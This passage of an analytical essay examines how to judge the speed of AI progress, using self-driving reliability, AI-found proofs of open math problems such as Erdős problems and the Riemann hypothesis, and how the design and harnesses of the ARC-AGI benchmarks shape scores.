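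Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide useful evidence sooner. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than a human benchmark for the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, and serious crashes are rare enough that the exact figure is uncertain. But a reduction this large across the whole driving record is far stronger evidence than a series of flawless rides.

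In August 2025 Waymo had about 2,000 vehicles in its commercial fleet, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week. The cars work within mapped areas, and a car that can't determine how to proceed can stop and send a request to a remote employee, who may pick a lane or draw a path. Karpathy considers self-driving far from finished because he defines finished as a service so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence. He is right by that standard, but a large paid service already exists, so a forecast has to specify which of these two milestones it is about.

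### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work after a demonstration a "march of nines". Success 90 per cent of the time is one nine, 99 per cent is two, and 99.9 per cent is three. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Each nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, so by this rule steady work reduces failures exponentially, though the public may see no improvement. A passenger who takes ten rides will probably notice the difference between 90 and 99 per cent, but not between 99.9 and 99.99.

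He estimated that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, going from one nine to six would take 8 to 12.5 years. This is one person's rough recollection, and he did not say what counted as a failure. It is still useful for breaking down the time from demonstration to product, which is roughly the number of nines still needed multiplied by the time each one takes.

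The number needed depends on what a mistake costs. If a success is worth B and a failure costs C, using the machine pays when its success rate is above

C / (B + C)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, a machine is worth using when it succeeds more than half the time. If a failure does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 91 per cent, and if it does a million times as much, to 99.9999 per cent. At Karpathy's pace, improving a machine from 91 to 99.9999 per cent would take about a decade of work.

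Mistakes mattered less for image generators, because users could see a bad picture immediately and discard it. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and was selling access by July, although the program often put objects in the wrong places. Anyone who had used self-driving cars to predict the time from demonstration to product would have been wrong by many years.

For a mistake to do little harm, someone also has to notice it. Karpathy puts much production software in the same class as driving, because an error can leak millions of people's personal data. Such an error may go unnoticed for months in a program that passed a quick inspection.

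Home robots do both kinds of task. An owner can refold a badly folded shirt, but a robot that drops a pan of hot oil or falls on a child could cause a serious injury. According to SMARTmania, 1X has blocked NEO from cooking at first.

Even where robots need fewer nines of reliability than self-driving cars, each nine may take longer to reach. Any car with cameras can record a person driving, which is what the software must learn, but nobody has a comparable supply of recordings of robot hands doing housework. 1X hopes to collect such recordings from customers' homes, partly through its remote experts.

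The date of the first sale is also a poor measure of progress, because a company can sell a robot that barely works alone if those experts can take over. Waymo similarly sold rides while safety drivers were still in the cars. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first. A good test of that claim would be the share of working time in which a person controls the robot. One expert can support at most five robots if that share is 20 per cent, and at most fifty if it falls to 2 per cent.

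## Mathematics: solved problems and the number attempted

A mathematical problem stays solved after one success, whereas a home robot is useful only if it succeeds almost every time. Other people can check a proof line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on who or what produced it or how many attempts came before. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a set of formulas he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. They disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that a proof-checking program verified the counterexample within a day.

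A correct proof of an open problem is very strong evidence that a system can do such work, because a program can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question but has almost no chance of guessing pages of valid argument. The proof is poor evidence of how often the system succeeds. A system that solves half the problems it attempts needs about 20 of them to produce ten solutions, and one that solves one in a thousand needs about 10,000, yet the two lists of solutions could look the same. A reader needs to know how many problems the developer tried and whether somebody had already solved them.

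### Answers that were already in the library

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and had partial results on another eleven. Bloom objected at once. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed. The researchers involved admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

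Finding a forgotten paper is useful, especially when its author used unusual terms. But it is evidence of skill at searching, so a forecaster who counted the ten problems as new proofs would have misjudged what GPT-5 could do. The same confusion arose in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. Liu notes that one of these problems, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

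Google DeepMind then ran its agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on all 700 conjectures that Bloom's site labelled open. AI screening narrowed the output, and human experts judged what remained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports results on 13 problems, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Liu counts only four that Aletheia solved on its own.

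| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem that Aletheia helped to close | 13 | 1.9% |
| Seemingly new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |
| Solutions that Liu credits to Aletheia alone | 4 | 0.6% |

*From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate at proving things. The 13 include solutions found in the literature, and the 700 are problems that a website listed as open, though nobody had checked them one by one. At least eight had already been solved, and some of the 687 problems outside the 13 may have forgotten solutions too. Even so, the study was far more informative than the October announcement, because DeepMind attempted every problem on a list that somebody else had made.

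### Sixty-eight problems and six headlines

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) argues that AI's recent successes on open problems do not amount to a systematic study. Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty, and many of those solved by AI had previously attracted little attention. To make a harder test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Every model gets one attempt at each conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It must produce a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

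Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups, and across all attempts Astra solved five. An honest writer could choose any of these headlines:

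| Figure | Possible headline | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 solved across all attempts | AI settles five important open problems | The 63 that Astra never solved |
| 2 of 68 in the official run | The best AI fails on 97% of open problems | Bloom picked especially hard ones |
| 0 of 68 for each of four models | Most leading models can't solve any | They had one attempt each, at $300 |
| $47 for the cheapest solution | AI settles an open problem for under $50 | The cost of all the failures |
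| Over $220,000 for all attempts | Each solved problem costs $44,000 | The official run cost only about $20,000 |
| 17 of 68 solved by 29 October | A quarter of the problems fall within three months | Anyone's solution counts, at any cost |

The last row comes from the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which lists solutions by anyone, human or machine.

Astra could nearly always solve two of the problems, sometimes solve three others, and rarely or never solve the rest, so its score of 3 per cent is not its chance of solving any one problem. When Epoch AI repeated the attempts, Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. If its chance on every problem had been 3 per cent, the probability of six successes in six attempts would have been less than one in a billion. Astra also failed in all 172 attempts at problems other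 than these five. A second official run would probably have given the same score, since each solution to the three problems it solved less reliably cost more than $300.

The scores of zero are less certain. The formula for a perfect record in robotics, applied to failures instead of successes, shows that a model that fails 68 times out of 68 could still have a success rate of up to 4.3 per cent, which is higher than Astra's score. Astra solved two problems on every repeated attempt, and no other model solved either, so none is likely to match its reliability on those two. But a model that could solve each of them half the time would miss both in one run out of four.

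Two features of the benchmark make AI look weaker. First, Bloom could choose only open problems, so he had to leave out those AI had already solved, which he estimated at three to five of similar quality. If the list had included four of those, AI's total would have been 6 out of 72, or 8 per cent, although different systems solved them under unknown conditions. Second, writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version, which had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite, ran to 1.2 million lines.

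### Ninety-eight per cent on another test

In September 2026 Astra solved almost every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of an older Epoch AI benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) gives 97.6 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the best model when the tier launched in July 2025. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

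Tier 4 differs from Bloom's list in that its problems have known answers, so there is certain to be something to find. It also requires less, since Epoch AI has the model submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and a model may reach the right number through a pattern it can't prove. Astra's scores of 98 per cent and 3 per cent are both fair measurements, but a forecaster who saw only one would badly misjudge its ability.

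The problems also changed between the two Tier 4 scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors as FrontierMath overall, and every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58 per cent in 2025. The rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent therefore reflects both better models and corrections to the test.

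Most of the increase is still real. On the same assumption, about 29 of the original 50 problems were sound. The best model of July 2025 solved two or three problems in total, so it solved at most about 10 per cent of the sound ones. If those 29 stayed in the corrected set, Astra missed at most one and solved at least 97 per cent of them. This fourteen-month increase on the unchanged problems is the part that a forecaster can compare. An exact figure would require running the 2025 model on the corrected set. Because the tier is now saturated, it can't show whether progress has continued at that speed.

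### Seven hundred manuscripts from four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unnamed internal model. They claim solutions or partial solutions to problems across most of mathematics, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

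OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing how many problems it attempted. It had not done so in August, when it announced solutions to ten open problems, and Willison (2026) remarked then that there was no news of how many problems it had spent money on without success. The new figure still doesn't give a clear success rate. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 problems gives 18 per cent, which is too high because one result can fill several manuscripts. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives 9 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. If that share applies to the families, about 156 of them have one, which is 4 per cent of the problems. The true rate could be higher than any of these, since OpenAI left out solutions it considered minor.

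It also matters who chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, because those problems are very specific or go against what experts believed. A model that picks its own questions can pick ones it is likely to answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders judge how hard the whole set was.

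OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The three withdrawals, out of 722 manuscripts (0.4 per cent), don't give an error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and worries mainly about those without a Lean proof. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking agent, found mistakes in eleven of the manuscripts. Liu works on such agents and has an interest in their success. This count can't give an error rate either, unless the manuscripts checked were picked at random.

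Mathematicians disagreed about the quality. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he read cited other authors better than earlier AI work had, and Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Such a paper may still be correct, but few people will be able to check it without a Lean proof.

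Bloom's list offers a partial check. He drew it up in August, two months before the release, so OpenAI had no say in which problems were on it. Epoch AI credits the release with solving many of the 17 listed problems that have since been solved, and Astra had solved five of those in Epoch AI's own attempts. The internal model could therefore solve some problems that a hostile judge could not dismiss as easy. It is still unclear how many attempts it needed and at what cost.

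### What a proof checker settles

Lean's *kernel*, a small piece of code, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Like AlphaCode's tests, the kernel can pick out the rare success, but its check is almost perfect.

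The kernel can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one that mathematicians care about, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about the ten results of August 2026. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Epoch AI handles the first task by fixing the formal statements in advance. Its checking software, Comparator, accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the fixed statement and adds no forbidden assumptions.

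The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid, along with a Lean version of about 230,000 lines. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Liu stresses that this is a different question from the better-known one, which concerns a fluid with no outside force. Critics also dispute whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which Lean can't check.

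Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish who had the ideas. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem. They alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing, which OpenAI denies. That sum is 50,000 times what Epoch AI allows for one problem, so if it is right, the success is little evidence of what the model can do on an ordinary budget. If the ideas came from Alpöge and Buckmaster, the success is also weaker evidence of what the model can do without people.

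On 20 November the two mathematicians posted a proof, made with a lot of help from AI, for the case without an outside force. Nobody had independently checked it when Liu wrote later that month. Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note.

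Nobody disputed the formal statement this time, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. Sutherland also ran his own check and, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

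By early December mathematicians accepted that the proof was correct, but they did not yet understand it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Fields medalist James Maynard of Oxford as "super excited" by the solution but finding it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, whose rules predate such systems. Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his own command of the subject. The proof is therefore evidence of what a strong mathematician and a strong model can do together. But it solved only one problem, and a failed attempt would not have been worth announcing, so it can't show how many other famous problems the same effort would solve.

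### How new the results were

In September 2026 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender attacked the summer's announcements in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*. They argue that experts who examined the mathematical results found them less novel than they first looked, and that policymakers should listen to independent specialists instead of the companies.

The October 2025 episode is the clearest case in their favour, and OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 are another. One proved the existence of a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic object mathematicians had long looked for. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had brought the problem closer to a solution, and that OpenAI's press release did not mention them. He thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper itself, and blamed the "big PR machine".

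The objection is weaker against the unit-distance result of May 2026. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the proof, and Liu reports that many consider it worthy of a top journal because its method was new. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman recalls in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that he once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. Days after the result, Anthropic reported that its own model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Gebru and Bender also wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although a person working without AI had nearly finished a rival 900-page proof when Alpöge announced his.

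They are right that a company's announcement is a bad guide to novelty. But a proof that builds on two recent papers is still a proof, and most human mathematicians work that way. The useful comparison for judging the speed of progress is with what earlier models could do with the same papers, which the August announcement did not include. thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that it was unclear how much better Astra was at mathematics than Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. If those models could also have solved some of the ten problems, part of the apparent improvement came only from somebody attempting them.

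### From zero to a few per cent

Defenders of the AI results reply that even a low success rate on open problems is remarkable, because the rate was recently zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that AI still found high-school mathematics challenging in mid-2024. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished lemmas from their own research. Experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Scientific American commented that even a few valid solutions would probably have been impossible only months earlier.

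This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that 3 per cent means failure. Within about two years, AI went from being unable to do original mathematics to being able to do it. The number of solved problems is harder to use as a measure of speed, because the number of attempts grew as well. If a system solves one open problem in 500, people who try it on 50 problems will probably see no successes, and people who try it on 5,000 will see about ten, without any improvement in the system. Attempts at Erdős problems increased sharply during 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. We would expect the list of solved problems to grow from the increase in attempts alone, even if better models also contributed.

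Repeated tests with a fixed number of problems avoid this. First Proof ran a second batch of ten problems in June 2026, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven basically right. But the problems were new, and with only ten of them a difference of one or two could easily be chance, so we can't tell from the two batches how fast models improved between them.

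Bloom's list is better suited to measuring the rate of progress, provided that Epoch AI keeps the budget the same. Solutions to 17 of its 68 problems are now public, and models trained on them could score by recall. Epoch AI plans to remove solved problems for such models and compare every model on the rest. Astra scores zero on the remaining 51, because both of its official successes are among the 17. If a later model scored 3 per cent on those 51, comparing that with Astra's 3 per cent on the full list would seem to show no progress since September 2026, although the later model would have solved problems that Astra could not.

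## ARC-AGI: how a benchmark's design shapes the apparent speed of progress

A benchmark can hide progress, as Bloom's list might, but it can also make progress look faster than it is, or make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. The ARC-AGI tests are a good example. Their designers have published three versions since 2019, and on each one language models started near zero and then improved very quickly.

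### From coloured grids to games

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of grids made up of coloured cells. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

In a very easy puzzle, one pair might show a red cell in the top left corner becoming a blue cell in the top right corner. In another pair, a red cell one column in from the left edge becomes a blue cell one column in from the right. The rule is to mirror the grid and turn red cells blue. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives mirroring and recolouring as examples of such rules.

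Chollet wanted to test learning instead of knowledge. He argues that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, and that a skill such as playing chess is only a product of it. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule, so a system can't memorise the answers, and comes with only a few examples, which are too little data for ordinary machine learning. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Official scores come from puzzles that are not public.

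ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into its matching hole. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that people took 2.7 minutes on average, whereas they could solve many of the older puzzles almost instantly.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains the scoring. If a good human player needs h moves to finish a level and the AI system needs a moves, then, up to a cap, its score for that level is

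(h / a)²

A system that matches the human baseline for number of moves scores 100 per cent, one that needs twice as many scores 25 per cent, and one that needs four times as many scores 6 per cent. The testers stop a run at five times the baseline, so a system that needs more moves than that scores zero. A model could therefore improve from ten times the baseline to six times without gaining a point, and later gain 75 points by cutting its moves from twice the baseline to the baseline.

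The foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. It had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, so a model can score well below 100 per cent and still play better than most people.

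### One model at two budgets

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models' scores on version 1 rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. ARC Prize ran o3 on the same 100 hidden puzzles with two different amounts of compute.

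| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The larger run used about 172 times as much computing as the smaller one and roughly halved the number of failures. The 12-point gain came entirely from the extra computing, so a forecaster who compared the larger run with a cheap run of an older model would overestimate how much the models had improved. ARC Prize put the price of a human solver at about $5 a puzzle.

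The dollar figures are rough because OpenAI had set no price for this version, so the foundation had to use other models' prices. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives an early figure of $6,677 for the smaller budget on 400 public puzzles, or $17 each. For the larger run, Pfister and Jud give a total of about $346,000, while Chollet and colleagues estimate $20,000 a puzzle, which would come to $2 million. The ratio of 172 is safer to use because it doesn't depend on the price.

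OpenAI had also trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and it later released a different model under the same name. The released o3 scored 53 per cent on version 1 at its medium setting.

How large the leap looks depends on which systems a forecaster had been following. Among general language models, the best score rose within a year from 5 per cent to 75.7 per cent, the score of o3's smaller run. But specialised programs had already reached 20 per cent in 2020, 34 per cent by early 2024 and 55.5 per cent later that year, so o3's smaller run was 20 points above the best of them.

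Pfister and Jud doubt that o3's result showed much intelligence. They argue that a solver can check a possible rule against the example pairs before answering, so a program can succeed by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. They add that most problems outside such puzzles don't allow this. They are right about the early contests, in which brute-force search won by solving 20 per cent of the puzzles and all the entries together solved 49 per cent. Their explanation works less well for o3, which got most of its score with only six samples per puzzle. It could have tried many ideas within each sample, but Chollet argues that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to the same score.

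### Three per cent, then ninety-five

In May 2025 the released o3 scored 3.0 per cent on version 2. The same model scored 53.0 per cent on version 1, so the whole difference came from the test. The smaller o3-mini also scored 3.0 per cent on version 2, though it was almost 20 points behind o3 on version 1. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5 per cent as meaningful, because a system can get that far through accidental patterns.

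According to OpenAI's own table, by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0 per cent on version 2 and 98.5 on version 1, and Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 and 97.5. A forecaster who thought the 3 per cent showed a lasting obstacle would have been badly wrong within sixteen months.

Some of the rise may have come from practice on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. Yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. The foundation considers this strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also believes that developers' models have practised on a very large number of similar puzzles, whether accidentally or deliberately. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions.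 Such a model can do well on hidden puzzles without having seen them, but part of its skill would be specific to ARC.

Version 3 therefore uses hidden games that are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. At launch, the best score was 0.50 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

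### The harness effect

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model on the same hidden games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows four of the six settings for how much the model reasons, and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

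| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the run cost less. The apparent value of reasoning also depended on the harness, since scores varied by 45 points across effort settings in one and by only three in the other.

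The foundation prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The foundation also believes that a future AGI, a system that could learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to win with it. The foundation had good reason to distrust specially built harnesses. One that researchers at Duke University developed using three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but the model's score on yet another game stayed at 0.0.

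OpenAI had made its case in July, after investigating Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT.

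OpenAI's figure better describes what a customer can get, because any developer can use those settings and they aren't specific to these games. The foundation had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in companies' products.

However, 62.7 is the better figure for judging speed, because the earlier models' official scores also came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 beside Sol's 7.8 and mentioned the different harness only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's coverage had repeated this comparison without the caveat. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8 to 62.7, is still very large.

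Part of that improvement may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize describes a compact shorthand that Astra invented to record positions, rules and plans. A model needs such notes less if its software preserves its reasoning, so testing Sol on the hidden games with its reasoning preserved would help to separate the effect of better notes from other improvements. Sol's score of 38.3 per cent can't replace that test, because it comes from the public games, which are easier.

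TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five published scores after the launch, though some later changed back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI is less critical because scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, but he suggests that companies explain any revision.

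### Why steady growth looks like a leap

Even with a fixed harness and budget, a test score doesn't rise in proportion to ability. A common assumption is that it follows a logistic function, which has the shape of a stretched S:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability))

Here, an ability of zero means the model gets half the questions right. The table shows what happens if ability grows by one unit every quarter.

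| Quarter | Ability | Score | Gain since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 1 point |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 3 points |
| 3 | −2 | 11.9% | 7 points |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 15 points |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 23 points |
| 6 | 1 | 73.1% | 23 points |
| 7 | 2 | 88.1% | 15 points |
| 8 | 3 | 95.3% | 7 points |
| 9 | 4 | 98.2% | 3 points |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 1 point |

The score takes about six quarters to rise from 5 to 95 per cent, but only two of those to rise from 27 to 73. An observer would see stagnation, then a leap, then a halt, although the model improved at the same pace throughout. The curve is steep in the middle because many questions are about equally hard, so the model becomes able to answer them at about the same time. If the designers had spread the difficulty evenly over a wide range, the score would have risen in a nearly straight line.

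A forecaster can reverse the formula to estimate ability from a score:

ability = ln(score / (1 − score))

On version 2, scores rose from 3.0 to 95.0 per cent in sixteen months, a gain of 6.4 units, or 1.2 units a quarter. This is roughly the pace in the table, so steady growth could explain the whole rise. The starting point is doubtful, though, because a score of 3 per cent may reflect accidental patterns rather than ability.

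Steady growth is a much less convincing explanation for o3's jump on version 1. The rise from 5 to 75.7 per cent is about four units in one year. If language models had been improving at that rate since 2020, GPT-3 would have solved about one puzzle in 200 million. A real acceleration is more plausible, and the new kind of reasoning model is the obvious cause, though training on public puzzles and extra computing probably contributed.

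The formula is unreliable near the ends of the scale. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent at one reasoning setting and 98.6 per cent at a higher one. By the formula, these scores are 2.7 units apart, as far apart as 21 and 79 per cent.

Units from different tests are not comparable either. In the Standard harness, the best score on version 3 rose by 5.8 units in under six months, more than twice the pace on version 2. But scores rise faster on a test whose questions are all about equally hard, and squaring the ratio of moves made this rise even steeper, so the comparison can't show whether AI was improving faster in 2026 than in 2025.

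### Questions chosen because models fail

Designers of new tests usually want questions that current models can't answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-level academic questions released in 2025, went further. Its makers removed questions that leading models could already answer. They did this because models had passed 90 per cent on popular older tests, which left little room to measure improvement (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

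As with the tests Bowman criticised, this puts the first scores near zero by construction. It can also make the next models' progress look dramatic. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the designers build a test from the 100 it missed. It scores zero on that test. A successor that answers 950 of the original questions correctly, including all of the first 900, scores 50 per cent on the test, although the improvement on the full set is only from 90 to 95 per cent.

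Some of the rise may not reflect progress. If the model always answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, never answers 100, and gets the other 100 right half the time, screening out the questions it answers correctly in one attempt leaves about 150. About 50 of those are questions it gets right half the time. On the new test it would get about 25 of them right and score about 17 per cent without having improved.

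Screening out questions that models answer correctly also distorts measures of calibration, which compare a model's stated confidence with its success rate. Margondai and colleagues cite calibration errors above 70 per cent for the first models tested on Humanity's Last Exam. But a perfectly calibrated model that is 80 per cent sure of each of 100 answers will get about 20 wrong, and a test of only those 20 would show 80 per cent confidence and no correct answers. The models may well have been overconfident, but the screening would have made them look more so.

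By September 2026, according to OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 65.0 per cent on the exam with tools and GPT-6 Astra had scored 57.2 per cent. Later models are easier to compare because nobody screened the questions against them. Astra was five points ahead of Fable 5.1 on ARC-AGI-2 but eight points behind it on the exam, which is one reason to combine several benchmarks.

### What the score stands for

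*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. According to Margondai and colleagues, a large 2025 review of language-model benchmarks found weaknesses in the construct validity of nearly all of them. Either the designers had defined the quality poorly or the tasks did not represent it well. A score can therefore rise quickly while the ability named in the benchmark's title rises slowly, or the reverse.

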